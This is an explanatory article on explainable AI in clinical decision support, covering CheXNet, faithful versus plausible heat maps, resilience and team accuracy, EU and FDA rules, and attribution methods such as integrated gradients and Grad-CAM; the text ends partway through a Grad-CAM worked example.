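# Explainable AI in clinical decision support: methods, error detection and resilience

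## What is an AI decision support system, and what counts as an explanation of its output?

A clinical decision support system is software that gives a clinician patient-specific information or advice for a decision that the clinician still makes. Older systems match a patient's details against a handwritten knowledge base, often a set of if-then rules. Newer ones run a model trained on the records or images of earlier patients. Radiologists use such models to read mammograms, find lung nodules and flag bleeding inside the skull. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (Durak, Akinci D'Antonoli and colleagues, 2026) reports that most of these models give a prediction without showing what it is based on.

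Explainable AI is a set of methods for explaining an AI system's output. The most familiar kind of explanation is a heat map over a medical image, with warm colours on the region that raised the system's score. It is an open question whether such a map helps a clinician notice a wrong prediction, and people who debate it often mean different things by "explanation".

### One chest X-ray, from image to decision

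Suppose a patient has a cough and a fever, and the chest X-ray goes to a system built around CheXNet, a neural network that Rajpurkar and colleagues presented in *CheXNet* (2017). The model is old, but its workings are easy to follow. The software first shrinks the image to 224 by 224 pixels, according to *Predicting intubation support requirement of patients using Chest X-ray* (2020). The network therefore receives a grid of about 50,000 brightness values instead of the full-size image that the radiologist reads.

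Those values pass through 121 layers, nearly all of them convolutional layers. A convolutional layer holds a set of filters, each a small grid of weights, typically 3 by 3. The software lays a filter over a patch of the image, multiplies each weight by the pixel value beneath it, adds up the nine products and writes the sum into a new grid. Then it moves the filter along and repeats. The finished grid is a feature map. For an image $x$ and a filter $w$, the value at position $(i,j)$ of the map is

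$$F_{ij} = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_{a=0}^{2}\sum_{b=0}^{2} w_{ab}\,x_{i+a,\,j+b}\Big)$$

where the max replaces negative sums with zero. A filter with negative weights on its left and positive weights on its right gives high values wherever dark turns to bright, so its feature map traces one edge of each rib. Later layers apply their filters to the feature maps of earlier layers, and the patterns they respond to become more abstract with depth, as *Predictive modelling of brain disorders with magnetic resonance imaging* explains. The end of the network combines the last feature maps into a single number, the output score $s$, and a fixed formula turns the score into a probability, $p = 1/(1+e^{-s})$. A score of 1.5 becomes 0.82.

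CheXNet's developers took starting weights from a network trained on everyday photographs, according to *Context Learning for Bone Shadow Exclusion in CheXNet Accuracy Improvement* (2020), and then adjusted them using 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients. For each training image, the program compares the network's probability $p$ with the label $y$ (1 for pneumonia, 0 for none) and computes a loss, $-[y\log p + (1-y)\log(1-p)]$, which is large when the network is confident and wrong. It then computes the gradient, which gives how much the loss would change if each weight changed slightly. The program moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats the cycle many thousands of times. Several heat map methods also start from a gradient, that of the score with respect to each pixel, which gives the effect on the score of making that pixel a little brighter.

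Developers measure the system's performance on test data, which are images kept out of training. They set a threshold, say 0.5, above which the system raises a flag. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have pneumonia. If the system flags 80 of those 100, its sensitivity is 80%. If it correctly leaves 810 of the other 900 unflagged, its specificity is 90%. Both figures are respectable, yet fewer than half of the 170 flags are correct, and clinicians will see 110 cases in which the system is wrong (20 missed pneumonias and 90 false alarms). A lower threshold would detect more pneumonias but also raise more false alarms.

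CheXNet scored 0.435 on a measure that combines sensitivity with the share of flags that are correct, against an average of 0.387 for the radiologists it was compared with. The score does not show how the network reached its predictions. Later researchers repeatedly found that chest X-ray models used shortcuts, cues that predict the label in the training data but have no medical bearing on it. Durak and colleagues give the example of pneumonia models that relied on signs of a portable X-ray machine.

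Finally, the radiologist looks at the X-ray, the flag, the score of 0.82 and perhaps a heat map, considers them alongside the patient's fever and blood results, and makes a decision.

### Why nobody can read the reasons off the weights

CheXNet's developers can print every weight in the network, but they cannot say what most of the weights mean. A network of this kind can have millions of them (Amann, Blasimme and colleagues, 2020, *Explainability for artificial intelligence in healthcare*). A weight in the sixtieth layer multiplies a value that depends on thousands of earlier weights and on a whole patch of the X-ray, so it corresponds to nothing a doctor could check, such as fluid or a rib. The zeroing step makes the weights even harder to interpret because it sets different parts of the network to zero for different images, so the same weight can raise the score for one patient and have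 no effect for the next. By contrast, when a bedside risk score gives two points for an age over 65, the doctor can see the effect of age on the score sheet.

### What counts as an explanation

An explanation is information meant to tell a person why a system produced an output. The 0.82 is not an explanation, because it gives the strength of the prediction but no reason for it. An estimate of the model's uncertainty may help a person decide how far to rely on the prediction, but it doesn't explain the prediction either.

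Explanations also describe the model, not the disease. A chart may show low blood pressure as the main contributor to a patient's risk score, but raising the pressure would not necessarily lower the risk. A September 2026 editorial, *Explainable artificial intelligence for trustworthy and human-centric healthcare*, warns against inferring cause from contribution.

Most explanations in radiology are post hoc, meaning that a separate method explains a black-box model's output after the model has been trained. The alternative is a model people can follow from the start, such as a short list of rules or a points score. In *To explain or not to explain?*, Amann, Vetter and colleagues (2022) caution that a decision tree or a regression stays interpretable only while it is small and its inputs make sense to the user.

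Explanations also differ in scope. Some describe a single prediction (a heat map for one patient), and others describe the whole model (a ranking of the inputs that matter most across all patients). Amann, Blasimme and colleagues compare this with laboratory tests, where doctors know in general which biochemical reactions produce a reading but cannot explain any individual result. AI systems can explain an individual result, which other diagnostic tests don't do, and most of the hope for explanations at the bedside depends on this ability.

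For catching errors, the most important distinction is between faithful explanations, which match what the model used, and plausible ones, which look right to a person. For example, an X-ray might show a real shadow in the lower right lung and a hospital marker in the corner, and the model's score might depend on the marker. A heat map that highlights the marker is faithful but implausible, and it gives the radiologist a useful warning. If the heat map highlights the shadow instead, it is plausible but unfaithful, and the radiologist cannot distinguish it by eye from the map of a model that works properly. Durak and colleagues therefore consider this the more worrying failure.

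Researchers have seldom checked which kind they had. Durak and colleagues cite a systematic review of radiology studies published between 2016 and early 2021, which found 179 studies that used explanation methods and only one that assessed the quality of the explanations with a formal measure. *Artificial intelligence for pneumonia diagnosis*, a review from September 2026, found that quantitative checks were still less common than the heat maps themselves.

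### Three users

*The role of explainability in creating trustworthy artificial intelligence for health care* (Markus, Kors and Rijnbeek, 2020) argues that what an explanation should explain depends on why someone wants it. In clinical AI, at least three groups want explanations, for different reasons.

Developers use explanations to look for defects before release. They can examine thousands of cases, tolerate complicated output and retrain the model if they find that it depends on a marker. Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2022) claim in *Why we do need Explainable AI for Healthcare* that developers discard most models before the test phase because explanation methods show them to be clinically implausible. They give no figures for this, but using explanations to look for defects is uncontroversial.

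A clinician must decide quickly whether to follow or override the system's output for one patient. General facts about the model are of limited help, because the clinician needs to know whether it is wrong about this patient's X-ray.

A hospital or regulator oversees the tool across many patients and wants to know when its performance drops and for whom. The law requires less explanation than people often assume. In 2016 the US Congress exempted some decision support software from regulation as a medical device, on four conditions. One, quoted in AuntMinnie's *LLMs in radiology may find opening in updated FDA guidance*, is that the software lets a professional "independently review the basis" for its recommendations. Another, according to the law firm Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), is that the software does not analyse medical images. A pneumonia detector therefore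 stays under the oversight of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) whatever explanations its maker adds. The European Union's AI Act will require makers of high-risk systems to design them so that hospitals can interpret the output, but Durak and colleagues report that the EU has postponed this duty for medical devices to August 2028. The Act's individual right to an explanation does not cover medical devices.

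### Does the clinician need an explanation?

Amann, Blasimme and colleagues argued in 2020 that doctors need explanations even from a fully validated tool, because some errors survive validation. Medical data contain noise and recording mistakes, so every model gets some cases wrong at random. Training data also never match later patients exactly, so a model makes systematic errors on the kinds of patient that the data under-represent. Sooner or later the doctor and the tool will disagree, and a probability alone doesn't show the doctor which is wrong. An explanation helps, they argued, because the doctor can check whether the factors behind the output make clinical sense. The doctor can then report the tool's failures to its developers, which would also bear on resilience, the capacity of the whole clinical system to notice failures and recover from them.

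Amann, Blasimme and colleagues say their claim holds mostly for systematic errors. If a model depends on the portable machine, a faithful heat map can show that, because the error has a visible cause. But if overlapping blood vessels look like a patch of pneumonia and the model responds to them, the map will highlight that patch and the explanation will look fine, even though the patient has no pneumonia. If the radiologist makes the same mistake, there is no disagreement to prompt a second look.

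The argument is also purely conceptual and is not based on an experiment with clinicians. It depends on a faithful explanation and a clinician with the skill and time to judge it. Amann, Blasimme and colleagues themselves expect that physicians will rarely have enough time to analyze closely why they disagree with the system.

In 2021, Ghassemi and colleagues questioned clinicians' ability to judge explanations. As Cinà and colleagues restate the objection, explanations can be useful in aggregate but not for the individual patient, because users often cannot tell whether an explanation is sensible for the case in front of them and fall back on unwarranted intuition. This is a particular problem with images, because a pixel has no meaning of its own. When a map highlights a region in which the doctor recognises a kidney, the doctor cannot know that the model responded to the kidney. *Dermatologist-like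 explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* describes the same problem for skin lesions. If the map marks the lower left of a mole, the dermatologist finds a suspicious feature there and assumes that the prediction was based on it, but the model could have responded to a ruler or a surgical pen mark in the same corner.

Cinà and colleagues reply that the objection applies mostly to certain kinds of data. In a health record, an input such as blood glucose has a plain meaning, and a doctor can judge whether the prediction should depend on it. The reply is fair for health records, but the objection still applies to X-rays.

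If clinicians can't rely on explanations when treating patients, the alternative is to rely on validation. Proponents argue that medicine already uses drugs whose mechanism nobody knows because trials show that they work. Cinà and colleagues call this a false choice because a hospital can demand both explanations and validation. They also point out that trials are slow and often enrol unrepresentative patients, and that a finished trial can't rule out a model becoming less reliable when its input data change.

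Amann, Vetter and colleagues studied a system in Copenhagen that analyses emergency calls and alerts the dispatcher to a likely cardiac arrest. Tested alone on past calls, it recognised more arrests than the dispatchers did, and faster. But in a randomised trial, dispatchers who received its alerts did not recognise significantly more arrests than those who worked without them, because they rarely acted on the alerts. Testing the model alone had not shown whether it would help dispatchers. The system gave no reasons for its alerts, and Amann, Vetter and colleagues suspect that this contributed to a lack of trust. However, the system also raised many false alarms, which would also explain why dispatchers rarely acted on the alerts, and the trial did not test a version with explanations.

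Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, advises dropping post hoc explanations and building models that people can understand in the first place. She argues that an explanation completely faithful to the black box would equal it, so nobody would need the original. Every post hoc explanation is therefore wrong somewhere, and one that agrees with the model 90% of the time misleads 10% of the time. Even an explanation that always matches the model's outputs may use different inputs. Heat maps also show which parts of an image affected the output, but not why. In one of her examples, the heat maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" on the same photograph look nearly identical.

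The argument is strong for explanations meant to represent the whole model, but weaker for partial ones. A statement such as "Covering this region lowers the score from 0.82 to 0.30" can be exactly true while leaving out almost everything the network computed. Its accuracy doesn't establish whether it is useful to a radiologist.

Rudin also disputes the usual defence of black boxes, that they are more accurate. Her main example comes from criminal justice, where a list of three rules, using little more than age and past offences, predicted rearrest about as well as COMPAS, a commercial score with more than 130 factors. She proposes that regulators ban a black box from high-stakes use wherever an equally accurate interpretable model exists, or at least make its sellers report how well interpretable models do on the task. Her argument is strong for tables of meaningful variables. She grants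 that deep learning brought major gains for images and that interpretability is harder to define there, but holds that developers can build in some forms of it without losing accuracy. Amann, Blasimme and colleagues doubt that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is always illusory, and expect some post hoc methods to have value regardless. Eight years after Rudin's paper, Durak and colleagues see a strong argument for preferring an interpretable model when its performance is comparable, but report that post hoc methods still dominate in the clinic.

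The three camps disagree less about whether explanations help developers than their papers' titles suggest. Ghassemi and colleagues accept explanations in aggregate, and Rudin writes that even a post hoc explanation would have exposed a network that relied on the word "portable" printed on X-rays. The camps still disagree about whether a heat map helps a clinician looking at a single image, which researchers can test. The September 2026 editorial describes the comparison they need, in which clinicians receive the same AI predictions with and without explanations and researchers count how often they accept right advice and reject wrong advice.

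## What would make a clinical system resilient to AI errors?

Counting how often clinicians accept correct advice and reject wrong advice measures individual decisions. But a hospital may use the same tool for years, and errors can arise as it buys new X-ray machines, its patients change and new diseases appear. Researchers call the ability to cope with these errors resilience. Some use the word for a property of the software, and others for a property of the whole hospital, including its staff, procedures and software.

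### Resilience as a property of the software

*Resilient Artificial Intelligence in Health* (Sáez, 2024) defines resilient AI as AI that can "adapt and react to unprecedented, uncertain, or undesired situations", with or without human help, both in training and in use. Adapting means updating the model with new information, and reacting means giving the user information that helps with the decision. Conventional developers, by contrast, train a fixed model on cleaned data and expect later inputs to be similar.

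Sáez illustrates the problem with an emergency call. A professor phones a dispatch centre about a 20-year-old student who is struggling to breathe. The caller reports no chronic respiratory disease, and an AI triage tool rates the case as not life-threatening. The centre sends a basic ambulance, and the student dies on the way to hospital. The autopsy shows a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. She had recently started taking oral contraceptives, which raise the risk of clots, but the tool did not have this information. In a variant, the call comes in March 2020 and the cause is COVID-19, which was not in the tool's training data.

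Sáez then describes how a resilient tool would handle the call. The tool estimates its uncertainty with Monte Carlo dropout, which runs the same case through the network many times, switching off a random selection of its units each time, and measures how much the answers vary. Wide variation marks the case as uncertain, so the tool asks about drugs and recent anxiety attacks. If it gets no answer and cannot retrieve the patient's record, it rates the call as life-threatening as a precaution. Over the following months, the tool's ratings are compared with what the hospitals found. When performance drops for newborns and older adults, the system links the drop to drug-resistant infections and suggests retraining.

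The case is invented, so it illustrates what Sáez wants from the software but is not evidence that the software would work. The safe default would send the better-equipped ambulance to every uncertain call, so a centre with few of them might have none left for the next patient.

Explanation is one of several ways to react in this scheme. Sáez wants predictions to come with explanations because explanations influence whether users follow the AI. Sáez lists them alongside uncertainty estimates, warnings about faulty inputs and comparisons with similar past patients. If the software automatically corrects a suspicious input, it should tell the user and show how much the correction changed the output. Sáez also wants self-updating software to give a clinical justification for each update, which would explain a change in the model instead of a single prediction.

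An explanation would probably not have saved the student. A faithful account of the first rating might have listed her age and lack of chronic disease, which were both true and would have reassured the dispatcher. It could not have included the contraceptives because the model had no information about them. In the improved version, the benefit comes from the uncertainty estimate and the question about drugs, not from an explanation.

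### Resilience as a property of the hospital

The second meaning comes from resilience engineering, a field that studies how people keep complex operations running when conditions change. Aviation and manufacturing used its methods before hospitals did. *Activities to Promote Resilience During Health Information System Transitions* (Fuller, Arnold and colleagues, 2023) follows the safety researcher David Woods in defining resilience as a system's ability to respond to unexpected demands so that normal operations can continue or resume. *Resilient Healthcare and the Safety-I and Safety-II Frameworks* (Deutsch, Van and Mossburg, 2022) applies the idea to the entire healthcare system, which must adjust while maintaining high-quality care.

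Erik Hollnagel, another founder of the field, proposed that resilient performance depends on the abilities to respond, monitor, anticipate and learn. *The problem with making Safety-II work in healthcare* (Verhagen, de Vos and colleagues, 2022) illustrates them with a hospital during the COVID-19 pandemic. The right-hand column below applies them to an invented hospital that uses a pneumonia detector.

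| Ability | In the pandemic (Verhagen and colleagues) | With a pneumonia detector (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor | Count COVID-19 admissions and staff off sick | Track how often radiologists overturn the tool's output, and for which patients |
| Respond | Change staff schedules and move non-urgent services out of the hospital | Override a wrong flag, or switch the tool off if errors accumulate |
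| Anticipate | Predict how rising infections will affect capacity | Test the tool on images from a new X-ray machine before using it on patients |
| Learn | Review what worked in earlier waves, and why | Find the cause of a cluster of errors and change the software or the workflow |

Some of these abilities depend on undocumented habits. Verhagen and colleagues describe an experienced secretary who kept a personal checklist for patients taking blood thinners before surgery, although this was not formally her task. When a treatment plan differed from standard practice, she phoned the physicians to ask whether the difference was intentional. A hospital that replaced her with scheduling software could lose this check without knowing it had existed.

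Managers may also misjudge how staff use software. At a large healthcare organisation introducing a new information system, Fuller and colleagues were asked for wording that would discourage staff from typing in a lab value instead of clicking on the one uploaded by a device. Interviews showed that the device took 15 to 20 minutes to connect and transmit the value, so staff almost never had anything to click on. Similarly, even a faithful heat map cannot help a radiologist who has thirty seconds if it takes a minute to load.

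Resilience engineers also hold that a system can fail when none of its parts has failed. Verhagen and colleagues give the example of emergency and hospital clinicians who each adapt sensibly to their own pressures but work at cross-purposes. This view led to Safety-II, whose proponents study why everyday work usually goes well, whereas those using the older approach, Safety-I, mainly investigate what went wrong. The evidence for Safety-II is thin so far. Verhagen and colleagues found few examples of researchers developing and testing interventions based on it, and Fuller and colleagues concede that their own argument is largely conceptual.

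The two kinds of resilience can conflict. Suppose radiologists have learned that their detector often mistakes overlapping blood vessels for pneumonia. If the software updates itself overnight, a different error may replace that one, and the radiologists' experience would then mislead them. Fuller and colleagues cite earlier work on such "automation surprises", which can lead a caregiver to respond inappropriately and harm a patient. Sáez's proposal to keep records of every self-update would reduce this risk only if somebody told the radiologists about the changes. The broader meaning of resilience is more useful for judging explanations, because an explanation has no effect on a patient until a person acts on it.

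### How resilience differs from accuracy and robustness

Accuracy is the share of cases that a model gets right on a particular set of test data. Robustness is the model's ability to keep its performance when its inputs change. Such changes are called distribution shifts, and Sáez distinguishes several kinds. Write $x$ for the X-ray and $y$ for the diagnosis:

- A new X-ray machine changes $p(x)$, the distribution of the images. The patients are the same, but their X-rays may be brighter or sharper.
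- A winter outbreak changes $p(y)$, the share of patients who have pneumonia.
- A new disease changes $p(y \mid x)$, the probability of a diagnosis given an image. In early 2020, a shadow that doctors had learned to attribute to familiar infections could have come from a new virus.

Developers can prepare a model for new machines by training it on images from many manufacturers, but they can't train it on a disease that nobody has seen. Resilience in the broader sense concerns what happens when the model meets conditions it can't handle. Even with a fragile model, a hospital can be resilient if its staff notice failures quickly and can work without the tool. A robust model may not be enough if nobody at the hospital would notice the one shift that the model can't handle.

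### Measuring the clinician and the AI together

Researchers can measure part of resilience in a reader study, an experiment in which clinicians judge a fixed set of cases under different conditions, such as with and without explanations. They divide the cases into those in which the AI's advice is correct (AI-right cases) and those in which it is incorrect (AI-wrong cases). Let $p$ be the AI's accuracy, $r$ the share of correct final decisions on AI-right cases, and $w$ the share of correct final decisions on AI-wrong cases. The accuracy of the clinician and the AI as a team is then

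$$A = p\,r + (1-p)\,w$$

In a hypothetical hospital, an AI reads 1,000 X-rays and gets 900 right, so $p = 0.9$. Without explanations, the radiologists decide correctly on 95% of the cases the AI gets right ($r$) and 60% of those it gets wrong ($w$). That makes 855 plus 60 correct decisions, or 91.5%. The hospital then adds heat maps, which make the radiologists more likely to agree with the AI, so $r$ rises by 4 points to 99% and $w$ falls by 10 points to 50%. The radiologists now make 891 plus 50 correct decisions, or 94.1%, a gain of 2.6 points.

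Later the hospital buys a new X-ray machine, and the AI's accuracy falls to 60%. If the radiologists behave as before, their accuracy is now 81.0% without heat maps (570 plus 240 correct decisions) and 79.4% with them (594 plus 200), so the heat maps now lower it by 1.6 points.

The effect of an explanation on team accuracy is

$$\Delta A = p\,\Delta r + (1-p)\,\Delta w$$

With $\Delta r = 0.04$ and $\Delta w = -0.10$, the net effect of the heat maps is zero when the AI's accuracy $p$ is $10/14$, or about 0.71. A hospital that tested the heat maps while its AI was 90% accurate would have had good reason to adopt them. But they would begin to do harm once accuracy fell below about 71%, when the hospital most needs its radiologists to catch errors. An average benefit measured while the AI is accurate can therefore hide a loss of resilience to its errors.

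The mix of cases in a study matters for the same reason. Researchers often include extra cases that the AI gets wrong, because an accurate AI produces few of them. If the AI were wrong in half the cases, the heat maps in the example would appear to lower accuracy by 3 points instead of raising it by 2.6, even though the radiologists behaved the same way. Two studies could therefore report opposite results for the same behaviour. If researchers report $r$ and $w$ separately, a hospital can insert its own value of $p$.

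It also helps to know how accurate clinicians are without AI. If the radiologists in the example would have correctly judged 80% of the AI-wrong cases on their own, a $w$ of 60% means that the AI's advice lowered their accuracy on those cases by 20 percentage points. This is the effect of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when other available evidence contradicts it.

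The calculation assumes that $r$ and $w$ stay the same when the AI gets worse, and they may not. Radiologists who see many errors may become wary, which would raise $w$ and lower $r$. A new machine may cause errors that are easier or harder to spot than those in the study. $w$ also measures correct decisions, which are the same as rejections of the AI's wrong advice only when the question has two possible answers. With five possible diagnoses, a doctor can reject the AI's wrong answer and choose another wrong one.

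### What team accuracy leaves out

Team accuracy describes a single period, so it doesn't measure how long a hospital takes to notice a problem. If the hospital in the example reads 200 X-rays a day without heat maps, the fall from 91.5% to 81.0% adds 21 wrong decisions a day. The hospital would make 63 additional errors if it noticed after three days and 1,260 if it noticed after sixty, even though its daily team accuracy would be the same in both cases.

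Once a hospital notices that an AI tool is making errors, it needs a fallback, such as enough radiologists to read every X-ray without the tool while the developers repair it. If the hospital depends on the tool to get through its daily workload, recovery may take weeks.

Reader studies also don't measure learning. The model and the cases are fixed, and nobody reports errors or retrains the model, so these studies cannot show whether a hospital will repeat a mistake. An explanation could help with learning even if it did nothing for $w$. For example, a radiologist might follow a wrong flag, but a developer who later examined the heat maps of fifty such errors might find that they all highlighted the same hospital marker.

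Finally, the formula gives every error the same weight. An explanation might lead radiologists to dismiss nine more false alarms among 1,000 patients but also to miss two more pneumonias. They would make seven fewer errors, and team accuracy would rise by 0.7 percentage points. But if a missed pneumonia does as much harm as ten false alarms, the two extra misses would do more harm than the nine dismissed false alarms would have done.

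### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act places requirements on high-risk systems. Such systems include AI that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, if the device must pass an independent assessment before sale.

Article 13 requires the system's output to be interpretable. It also requires the instructions to state the system's accuracy, its known limits and, where applicable, what the system can do to explain its output. It does not prescribe any particular method, such as a heat map.

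Article 14 requires that the people who oversee the system be able to understand its limits, notice malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, override that output and stop the system. Makers must also enable them to remain aware of automation bias. But people who are aware of a bias can still be affected by it, and the article sets no minimum for $w$, which measures how often clinicians catch a wrong output.

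As Sáez restates Article 15(4) of the Act, a high-risk system must be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its environment, particularly those that arise from its interaction with people or other systems. The Act requires organisational as well as technical measures, so the duty extends beyond the model, but it does not cover all four abilities. Designers choose how to meet the duty. Sáez suggests that the simplest measure could be for the system to stop, or warn its user, when something unexpected happens.

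Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of the AI's role in a decision that significantly affects them, and of the decision's main elements. The right applies only to systems listed in the Act's Annex III, so it does not cover medical devices. Sáez places the emergency dispatch tool in that annex, so a patient could ask the dispatch centre for an explanation, but it would come after the decision, too late to help anyone catch the error.

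The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, left the wording of these four articles unchanged but postponed the high-risk requirements, including Articles 13 to 15, to 2 August 2028 for medical devices and to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems. Lawmakers postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

Several provisions could weaken the effect of these requirements on medical devices:

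- A device type already on the market before August 2028 is exempt until its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.
- The European Commission may limit the requirements where device law already gives equal or better protection. It has until 2 August 2027 to specify the cases.
- The Omnibus softened a duty to train staff. Makers and users of AI must now support their staff's AI literacy but need not guarantee any particular level of it.

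The exemption gives makers a reason to leave an old design alone, which conflicts with Sáez's hope for software that keeps adapting. However, Sáez notes that under a recital of the Act, changes should not count as a substantial modification if the maker planned them in advance and the original assessment covered them.

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would also revise the rules for medical devices and amend the list of product laws in the AI Act's Annex I. A law's place in that list matters because Articles 13 to 15 do not apply directly to products in Section B. The Omnibus moved machinery there from Section A.

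### What the FDA expects

The current American guidance is the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which explains how the agency interprets the four conditions for exempting decision support software. The FDA issued it on 29 January 2026 to replace a version about three weeks old, according to the consultancy Innolitics' transcript of the text, *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026). The guidance is not binding. The law firm Covington concludes in its summary, *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), that the guidance is not a fundamental shift towards deregulation.

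The FDA interprets the condition about images strictly. Software remains a device if it enhances a medical image, measures something in it or locates a suspected nodule. Even a photograph counts as a medical image once software analyses it for a medical purpose. However, the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules against software that turns a radiologist's written findings into a draft summary with a diagnostic recommendation, as long as a professional reviews and finalises it. If the same software also analyses the image, it stays under FDA oversight.

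To meet the condition about reviewing the basis of a recommendation, the FDA recommends explaining in plain language how the developers built and validated the algorithm, what data they used and how it performed in clinical studies. Most of this describes the model as a whole. For the individual patient, the FDA says the software should point out missing, corrupted or unexpected inputs, and that it helps to show how the software applied its logic to that patient. The student's case shows the limits of this advice, since a tool can report a missing input only if its designers thought to ask for it.

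The FDA also considers how much time the user has. Automation bias can lead users to follow incorrect advice, or to fail to act because the software gave no prompt. Both errors become more likely under time pressure, because the user cannot weigh other information properly. The agency therefore holds that software for critical, time-sensitive decisions does not meet the condition that users be able to review the basis for its recommendations. By that reasoning, a tool like the one in Sáez's dispatch centre would remain a device in the United States, however good its explanations.

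## How do heat maps and other attribution methods work?

Developers usually explain a model's output for a single medical image with an attribution map, which scores each pixel or region for its part in the output. The software draws these scores as a heat map. Two attribution methods can produce different maps for the same X-ray and model because they define a pixel's part in the output differently.

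### Plain gradients

The simplest attribution map shows how strongly the model's score would react to a small change in each pixel. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, obtained such a map by treating the network as a linear model in the neighbourhood of one image $I_0$:

$$S(I) \approx w^{T} I + b, \qquad w = \left.\frac{\partial S}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}$$

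Here $S$ is the score for one diagnosis, and $w$ is its gradient, with one number per pixel. The map shows the size of each number but not its sign, so a bright spot marks a pixel where a small change would greatly raise or lower the score. The calculation takes little computing, since it needs only one pass forward through the network and one pass back from the score to the pixels.

A toy model has two pixels and the output $F = x_1 x_2$. If the pixels have the values 2 and 3, the output is 6. The gradient is 3 for the first pixel and 2 for the second, because the effect of brightening one pixel depends on the value of the other. If the first pixel rises by 0.1, the output rises by 0.3.

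The gradients, 3 and 2, accurately measure how the output responds to a small change in each pixel. But a radiologist who asks why the output is 6 wants to know how much of the 6 came from each pixel, and 3 and 2 do not add up to 6. Multiplying each gradient by its pixel's value gives 6 and 6, which add up to 12, twice the output.

Gradients can also miss the main reason for a prediction. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of $f(x) = 1 - \max(0,\,1-x)$, which rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. If a pixel has the value $x = 2$, the gradient is zero and the pixel is blank on the map, even though it is the only reason the output is 1. Similarly, if a large white patch on an X-ray has already raised the pneumonia score to its maximum, making the patch slightly whiter doesn't change the score. The patch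 is then blank on the map, and weak influences elsewhere in the image stand out instead.

### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues proposed a remedy called integrated gradients. The software starts from a baseline image $x'$, usually an entirely black one, and fades the X-ray in step by step. It computes the gradient at every step, averages the results and multiplies each pixel's average by the difference between the pixel and its baseline value:

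$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x_i')\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

The method now attributes part of the score to the white patch, because early in the fade the patch was still faint enough for a small change to affect the score.

For the toy model at (2, 3) with a baseline of (0, 0), the fade passes through the points $(2\alpha, 3\alpha)$. The gradient for the first pixel is $3\alpha$, which averages 1.5 over the fade, so the pixel's attribution is $1.5 \times 2 = 3$. The gradient for the second pixel is $2\alpha$, which averages 1, so its attribution is $1 \times 3 = 3$. The two attributions add up to the output of 6. The attributions always sum to the difference between the output for the image and the output for the baseline, a property Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness.

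The software approximates the integral with a finite number of steps. With 20 steps, the toy attributions are 3.15 each, and their sum is 5% too high. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the error within 5%, and they advise developers to check the sum and add steps if it is off. Integrated gradients therefore take 20 to 300 times as much computation as a plain gradient, which is still practical for one X-ray.

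The harder choice is the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend one that contains no signal and has an output near zero, such as a black image for photographs. But two baselines with an output of zero can produce different attributions. If the toy model's baseline is (2, 0) instead of (0, 0), the output is still 0. The first pixel now has the same value in the baseline and the image, so its attribution is 0, and the second pixel receives all 6.

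This matters for X-rays because air looks black, and a collapsed lung shows up as a dark area where air has replaced lung tissue. With a black baseline, the darkest pixels in that area get almost no credit, however much the model depended on them. A white baseline would give too little credit to the white patches of pneumonia. An average of many normal chest X-rays seems a more sensible baseline, but if a patient's ribs sit slightly higher than average, the map will show bright lines wherever the ribs don't match.

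A black image also isn't necessarily neutral for a model that had no black images in its training data. If the model gives the black image a pneumonia probability of 0.30, the attributions for an X-ray with a probability of 0.82 explain only the difference of 0.52. *Global Explanations of Neural Networks* (2019) described the choice of baseline as an open research question.

Sundararajan and colleagues applied their method to a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes. In the retinal photograph they published, the attributions were concentrated on a few spots that seemed to be lesions. The attributions were positive around the edge of each lesion and negative inside it, so the researchers inferred that the network relied on the boundary. Most heat maps show much less detail than this, but the result comes from a single image.

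Even a complete set of attributions doesn't show how the inputs work together. The models $x_1 x_2$ and $1.5x_1 + x_2$ both output 6 at (2, 3), and integrated gradients attribute 3 to each input in both cases. But setting the first input to zero reduces the output of $x_1 x_2$ to 0 and the output of $1.5x_1 + x_2$ to 3. A radiologist who sees only the attributions can't tell which model produced them. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not address interactions between inputs.

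They defended integrated gradients by arguing that it follows from a few reasonable requirements, or axioms. One is that two networks with identical outputs for every input should get identical attributions, however they are built. They also argued that integrated gradients was the only method of its type to satisfy certain sets of axioms. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that other researchers have since found counterexamples to these uniqueness claims, and repairs the argument with four new sets of axioms. These results do not determine which baseline a hospital should use for a chest X-ray.

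### Grad-CAM

*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) identified a different problem with pixel-level maps. On a photograph of a dog and a cat, the maps for "dog" and "cat" looked nearly identical. To produce a map specific to each class, the paper used the network's last convolutional layer, where the feature maps respond to abstract patterns but still preserve each pattern's location in the image.

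Grad-CAM, short for gradient-weighted class activation mapping, first computes the gradient of the score $y$ with respect to every cell of every feature map $A^k$. It averages the gradients within each feature map into one weight:

$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

where $Z$ is the number of cells. It then multiplies each feature map by its weight, adds the results and replaces negative values with zero:

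$$L = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Big)$$

Suppose a network has only two feature maps of 2 by 2 cells. The first responds to hazy patches, which raise the pneumonia score, and the second responds to a pattern that lowers it:

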